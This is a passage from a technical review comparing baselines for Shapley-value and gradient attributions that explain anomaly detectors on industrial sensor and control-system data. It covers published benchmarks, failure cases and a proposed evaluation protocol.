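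They then took normal test records and changed one feature in each by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it in the one binary data set. A good explanation should rank the changed feature first. They measured this by the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the changed feature's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. A random ranking would average about 0.41 with 6 features and 0.02 with 274.

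The table gives medians over the 24 combinations of data set and detector.

| Method | Baseline | Reciprocal rank | Share of records with changed feature in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | eight k-means centres | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| KernelSHAP | eight nearest normal records | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's method | score-minimising | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | mean of the training data | 0.69 | 0.82 |

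Only the first two rows differ in the baseline alone. The nearest records beat the cluster centres in 20 of the 24 combinations, by an average of 0.34. The other four combinations all come from the binary data set, which describes lymph nodes with 59 features. Both versions of KernelSHAP scored 0.08 on it, the same as a random ranking. When Takeishi and Kawahara changed two or three features instead of one, both versions again scored exactly at chance on this data set with every detector. This suggests that the calculation gave every feature the same value, which would be a technical failure rather than evidence about baselines.

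The small lead of the score-minimising baseline also comes from this data set, where it scored between 0.37 and 0.87. Without this data set, the medians for the score-minimising baseline and the nearest records are both about 0.76. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that nearby records work better than cluster centres, but little reason to prefer score-minimising baselines to nearby records.

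Integrated Gradients did almost as well as KernelSHAP with nearest records, even though its baseline was a single global mean. For a PCA detector that reconstructs the cluster centres well, Integrated Gradients from the mean and Shapley values against the centres would give nearly the same attributions. The detectors here are nonlinear, so the centres may have done badly not only because they were far from the observation but also because KernelSHAP creates abrupt composites.

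Ranking features by their raw errors also worked well with the reconstruction-error detector. It beat KernelSHAP with cluster centres on all six data sets and stayed within 0.10 of the score-minimising method on each. On these data, an engineer with this kind of detector would have gained little from Shapley values, and would have lost accuracy with the wrong baseline.

The altered records suit a nearest-neighbour search. Changing one of 166 features by two standard deviations hardly affects which records are nearest, so the search finds a baseline close to the original record. In a plant with few sensors or a large fault, the false reading can make the search choose a baseline from the wrong state, as it did for the stuck sensor. The data are also not time series and contain no start-ups or shutdowns, so the benchmark does not test baselines during transients.

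### Real anomalies without a known answer

Takeishi and Kawahara also explained the real anomalies in their data, but nobody had recorded which feature was responsible for each one. To get a reference answer, they trained a classifier on records labelled normal or anomalous and used KernelSHAP to find the feature that contributed most to its output. They kept an anomaly only if that feature's attribution was at least twice the next largest. Three of the six data sets had enough anomalies left to use.

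The advantage of the nearest records disappeared in this test. Both versions of KernelSHAP had a median reciprocal rank of 0.39, and each beat the other in six of the 12 combinations. The score-minimising baseline had a median of 0.66, but it scored 0.14 or less with every detector on the molecule data. Using the correction itself as the explanation, without calculating Shapley values, scored about 0.64 on the same data. Takeishi and Kawahara could not explain the difference.

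It is hard to tell whether nearby records stopped helping or the reference answers were poor. Those answers come from KernelSHAP, so they depend on its own baseline. A classifier may also recognise an anomaly from only one of several abnormal features, in which case the reference treats the others as wrong answers. Takeishi and Kawahara call the reference a surrogate and recommend tests supervised by experts in each field.

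### Attacks on industrial control systems

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested explanations on faults that unfold over time in industrial control systems (ICS), the networks of sensors, controllers and actuators that run plants. Their main tests used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators. Of these, 67 came from staged attacks on two water-system test plants and 89 from a simulator of a chemical process. They also released a set of 286 simulated manipulations, including more gradual ones that are harder to detect.

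Their neural networks forecast the next state of the plant from the previous 50 readings. They applied SHAP only to the forecast of the one feature with the largest error, so the attributions do not cover the whole anomaly score. They measured accuracy by the *average normalised rank*, which is the manipulated feature's position in the ranking divided by the number of features. Lower is better, and a random ranking would average about 0.5.

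At the moment of the alarm, ranking features by raw error put the manipulated feature first in 24% to 39% of the detected attacks, depending on the network, and in the top ten in 66% to 72%. SHAP did slightly worse, with average ranks of 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for raw errors.

The accuracy depended strongly on how soon the alarm came. The ranges below cover three types of network.

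| Time steps from start of attack to alarm | Detected attacks | Raw error | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 38–56 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.21–0.28 |
| 50–99 | 9–12 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.07–0.11 |
| 100 or more | 36–48 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.18–0.22 |

If the alarm comes early, most of the window still contains readings from before the attack. If it comes late, the rest of the plant has reacted to the manipulation and other sensors have become abnormal. SHAP did best when the alarm came between these extremes, although few attacks fell into that group. When Fung and colleagues instead started the input window exactly when the attack began, SHAP's average rank improved to between 0.14 and 0.17, about the same as for raw errors. An operator usually doesn't know the start time during an alarm, but could search for it afterwards in the plant's records.

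The results also depended on the type of manipulation. With the window aligned to the start of the attack, SHAP's average rank was 0.15 to 0.18 for sensors, 0.04 to 0.06 for actuators with continuous settings, and 0.28 to 0.33 for actuators with discrete settings, such as valves that are either open or closed. Larger manipulations were easier to locate.

SHAP did much worse on gradual manipulations than on sudden ones. Fung and colleagues compared a sudden change with a slow drift that reached the same size, using five cases in which all three networks detected every version. SHAP's average rank worsened from 0.17–0.22 for the sudden change to 0.36–0.46 for the drift, and the average delay before the alarm grew from about 200 seconds to 1,090–1,316 seconds. A held-start baseline would be of little use by the time of the alarm, because a window of 50 readings would contain only drifting data.

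These experiments do not vary the baseline within a method. Fung and colleagues list SHAP as a method that needs no baseline, although the SHAP library fills missing inputs from a background set. In a separate test, they changed one input by two standard deviations and made this change the only source of error. Neither Integrated Gradients with an average benign baseline nor a version with randomly sampled benign baselines did better than a simple gradient. Fung and colleagues suggest that no single baseline, or random sample of baselines, represents the normal behaviour of a control system well. This agrees with the case against global averages, but they did not test whether a baseline matched to the current regime would do better.

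SHAP also did better in that simplified test than on the attacks. For one network on the water-treatment data, the changed input ranked 2.6 on average with SHAP and 16.4 with raw errors. On the attacks, raw errors did better than SHAP at the time of the alarm. In Takeishi and Kawahara's altered records, as in the simplified test, nothing reacts to the changed value, so their results may also be too optimistic for a working plant.

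### When healthy sensors share the blame

The value function that Blum and colleagues tested, which needs no baseline, is a statistical classifier:

v(S) = −ln f(x_S)

Here f(x_S) is the probability density of the coalition's readings in normal operation. If the sensors are independent, the joint density is the product of the individual densities, so adding sensor i changes the value by −ln f(xᵢ) whichever sensors are already present. Since all these contributions are equal, their weighted average, the Shapley value, is v({i}), the value of sensor i alone. A test based on v({i}) therefore makes the same errors as a test based on the full Shapley value, but with 20 sensors it evaluates one coalition instead of about a million.

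Dependent sensors are different. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.8, sensor 1 reads its average, and sensor 2 reads a standard deviations away from its own average because of a fault. Leaving out constants that do not depend on the readings, the terms are:

| | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Change if switched first | 0 | 0.50a² |
| Change if switched last | 0.89a² | 1.39a² |
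| Shapley value | 0.44a² | 0.94a² |

The Shapley value of the healthy sensor, sensor 1, grows with the size of the fault, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Blum and colleagues' Shapley test therefore almost always flagged sensor 1 as anomalous when the fault was large. The single-term test avoided this error because it uses only sensor 1's own reading, which was normal.

In this example, the faulty sensor still has more than twice the Shapley value of the healthy one. An operator who inspects the highest-ranked sensor first would choose correctly, but one who inspects every sensor above a threshold would also check a healthy sensor. A benchmark that counts only the top-ranked sensor would not detect the failure that Blum and colleagues found.

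A better baseline does not fully solve this problem. The value function already uses the exact distribution of normal readings, which is more than any engineer could learn from training data. A baseline equal to the plant's true current state would solve it, because a healthy sensor that reads its baseline value receives an attribution of zero, but the operator doesn't know that state.

Fang and Blum suggest combining the two tests, because which one works better for two strongly correlated sensors depends on the sign of the correlation. An engineer could use the full Shapley value for positive correlations and the single term for negative ones, but this rule comes from cases with only two sensors and known distributions.

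### Why deletion tests are partly circular

Most real data sets have no record of the true fault, so researchers often use deletion tests, as Kim and Park did. But the values that replace the deleted inputs are themselves a baseline.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, designed a deletion test specifically for anomaly scores. They trained autoencoders on the sound of an industrial wood planer and explained anomalies such as broken or stuck boards. The test replaces the parts of a recording that an explanation highlights with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of them, then passes the edited recording through the detector again. The faithfulness score is

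max(1 − (error after replacement) / (error before replacement), 0)

A score near 1 means that replacing the highlighted parts removed nearly all the error. The reconstruction is a reasonable guess at what the machine would normally sound like, and it avoids the unnatural silence that zeros might create. But it comes from the detector under study, and a fault can distort it.

In the stuck-sensor example, the detector reconstructs the idle machine's readings of (5, 0) as (4, 2) and gives them a score of 5.

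| Sensor replaced | Faithfulness, using the reconstruction | Faithfulness, using the true reading of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (stuck) | 0.36 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 (healthy) | 0.96 | 0 |

An explanation that highlights the healthy sensor does much better on the test than one that highlights the broken sensor when readings are replaced with their reconstructions. The result is reversed when they are replaced with the true readings. For any PCA detector, replacing one reading with its reconstruction lowers the anomaly score by between one and two times that reading's squared raw error, so testing with reconstructions tends to favour explanations based on raw errors.

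Elrashid and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The most faithful explanation was a map of raw errors from an autoencoder trained to fill in masked parts of the sound. The researchers also compared the explanations with experts' marks of the abnormal seconds in 46 recordings. A gradient-based map matched these marks best, with an F-score of 0.63. The F-score combines the share of highlighted seconds that were abnormal with the share of abnormal seconds that were highlighted. The expert marks do not depend on replacement values, so they are a more independent check, although they give only the time of a fault and not its physical source.

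The same problem affects other kinds of data. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) evaluated 12 attribution methods on time-series classifiers, using 23 ways of replacing inputs. No replacement was best for every model and data set. An unsuitable one could push a classifier's confidence from 1 to 0 after a tiny change, even when the replaced readings were unimportant. They recommend using several replacements and deleting inputs in two orders, most important first and least important first. If the output falls equally fast in both, the replacement values may be causing the drop.

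In tests on images, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that a model can easily recognise which pixels a fixed value has replaced, and that the pattern of replaced pixels reveals information about the image's class. Estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding noise made different evaluation methods agree more often, but agreement doesn't establish which replacement is right. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared replacements for medical images, including the average of healthy patients' images. The results changed with the replacement, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one, so they rejected deletion tests as a meaningful measure of quality for their images.

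### Measuring whether the right sensor was found

A test on a known fault still needs a rule for scoring the explanation. One such rule is *top-k recall*, which extends the top-3 recall used for the water-treatment attacks to the k highest-ranked sensors, for any k.

The choice of k should reflect how many sensors an operator is willing to inspect. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of hypothetical lists from 1 to 5. A ten-sensor list that missed the true cause 5% of the time averaged 4.29, while a two-sensor list that missed it 20% of the time averaged 2.86. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that a baseline could be useful even if it doesn't always rank the faulty sensor first.

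Recall ignores how clearly an explanation separates the faulty sensors from the others. Mishra and colleagues, whose matched windows had the highest recall on the water-treatment attacks, therefore introduced a confidence-weighted score:

(1/|C|) Σ |φⱼ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

C is the set of truly faulty sensors, and the sum runs over those in the top k. In the three-sensor tank, the second sensor was faulty, and matching on the whole observation gave attributions of 0.44, 1.78 and 0.44. Top-1 recall is 1, but the confidence-weighted score is 0.67 because the faulty sensor received two-thirds of the total attribution.

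This measure has two drawbacks. It uses absolute values, so a large negative attribution to a faulty sensor can raise the score. It also divides by the number of faulty sensors, so even a perfect explanation of a two-sensor fault scores only 0.5. Yet Mishra and colleagues report 0.69 and 0.80 for an attack with two targets. Their calculation must have differed from the published formula, so the confidence-weighted figures need checking before anyone compares them with other results.

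Their temporal score measures how soon an explanation finds a faulty sensor and how long it keeps finding it. For a fault that starts at time t₀ and lasts for a time T, let t* be the first moment at which a faulty sensor enters the top k. The two components are

E = max(0, 1 − (t* − t₀)/T)

A = share of the fault's duration with a faulty sensor in the top k

The temporal score is the harmonic mean of E and A, 2EA / (E + A), unless the user gives one component more weight. A late start lowers both components, because A cannot exceed E.

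The temporal score can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in a single measurement. Suppose a fault lasts 100 seconds and a held-start baseline identifies the sensor immediately, but every attribution falls to zero after 30 seconds, when the window contains only faulty readings. A measurement in the first 30 seconds gives perfect recall. Over the whole fault, E is 1 and A is 0.3, so the score is 0.46. This calculation counts ties as misses. Otherwise, software that breaks ties by column order could count the sensor as found even when every attribution is zero.

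### A fair comparison of baselines

Takeishi and Kawahara compared different baselines, but not on time series. Fung and colleagues did use time series, but kept the same baseline throughout. A fair test would compare baselines on time series and hold everything else constant.

The tests would use the same detector, anomaly score and players (for example, one player per sensor) for every baseline. They would replace the target along with the inputs either for every baseline or for none. Every baseline would also use the same estimator and the same sampled coalitions, so that chance differences in sampling could not favour one of them. Baselines with several records would use equal numbers of records, as in Takeishi and Kawahara's comparison of eight centres with eight neighbours.

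The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Divide the recordings by date. Use the earlier ones to train the detector, compute averages and build the store of normal records. Choose settings such as the number of neighbours on a separate set of faults.
2. Label the later recordings by operating regime, and mark the transients between regimes.
3. Insert the same faults into steady periods and transients. The six types of fault in Mishra and colleagues' blast-furnace tests, from brief spikes to slow drifts, would be a suitable set.
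4. Make some faults shorter than the detector's window and others several times longer.
5. Explain every fault with every baseline at the same delays after its start, whether or not the detector has raised an alarm.

Splitting the data by date prevents a nearest-neighbour search from finding the original, unaltered version of the test window. If the search found that version, the baseline would differ from the test window only where the window had been altered, and the search would look far more accurate than it could be in use.

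Inserting a fault into a recording leaves the other sensors' readings unchanged. This is realistic if the faulty sensor's reading is only displayed to the operator, but not if a controller uses it, because the controller would respond to the false reading and change the plant's behavior, including what other sensors measure. Testing those sensors requires a simulator that computes the plant's response, like the one Fung and colleagues used.

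When a fault is inserted, the true readings are known. Using them as an additional baseline would give an upper limit on accuracy, because every healthy sensor would then receive zero attribution. The gap between this result and that of each practical baseline measures how much the baseline's errors reduce accuracy. The test should also include transients without faults, to measure how much each baseline attributes to healthy sensors whose readings are changing.

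The results need to be separate for each regime, because an overall average can hide the difference that matters. Suppose a test has 900 faults in steady operation and 100 in transients:

| | Steady periods | Transients | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 90% correct | 20% correct | 83% correct |
| Baseline B | 85% correct | 75% correct | 84% correct |

The two baselines look almost identical overall, but baseline A would be nearly useless during a start-up. Recordings from a plant that spends little time in transients would be this unbalanced unless the researchers deliberately placed more faults during transients.

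Each regime also needs enough faults. Since every baseline explains the same faults, only those that one baseline gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. With ten such faults, two equally good baselines would still split eight to two, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time. The 36 water-treatment attacks in Mishra and colleagues' test would leave very few such faults in each regime.

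Two simpler rankings, one by raw error and one by each reading's distance from its baseline, should go through the same test. If distance alone finds the faulty sensor as often as the Shapley value does, the improvement comes from the baseline, and the engineer can skip the coalition calculations.
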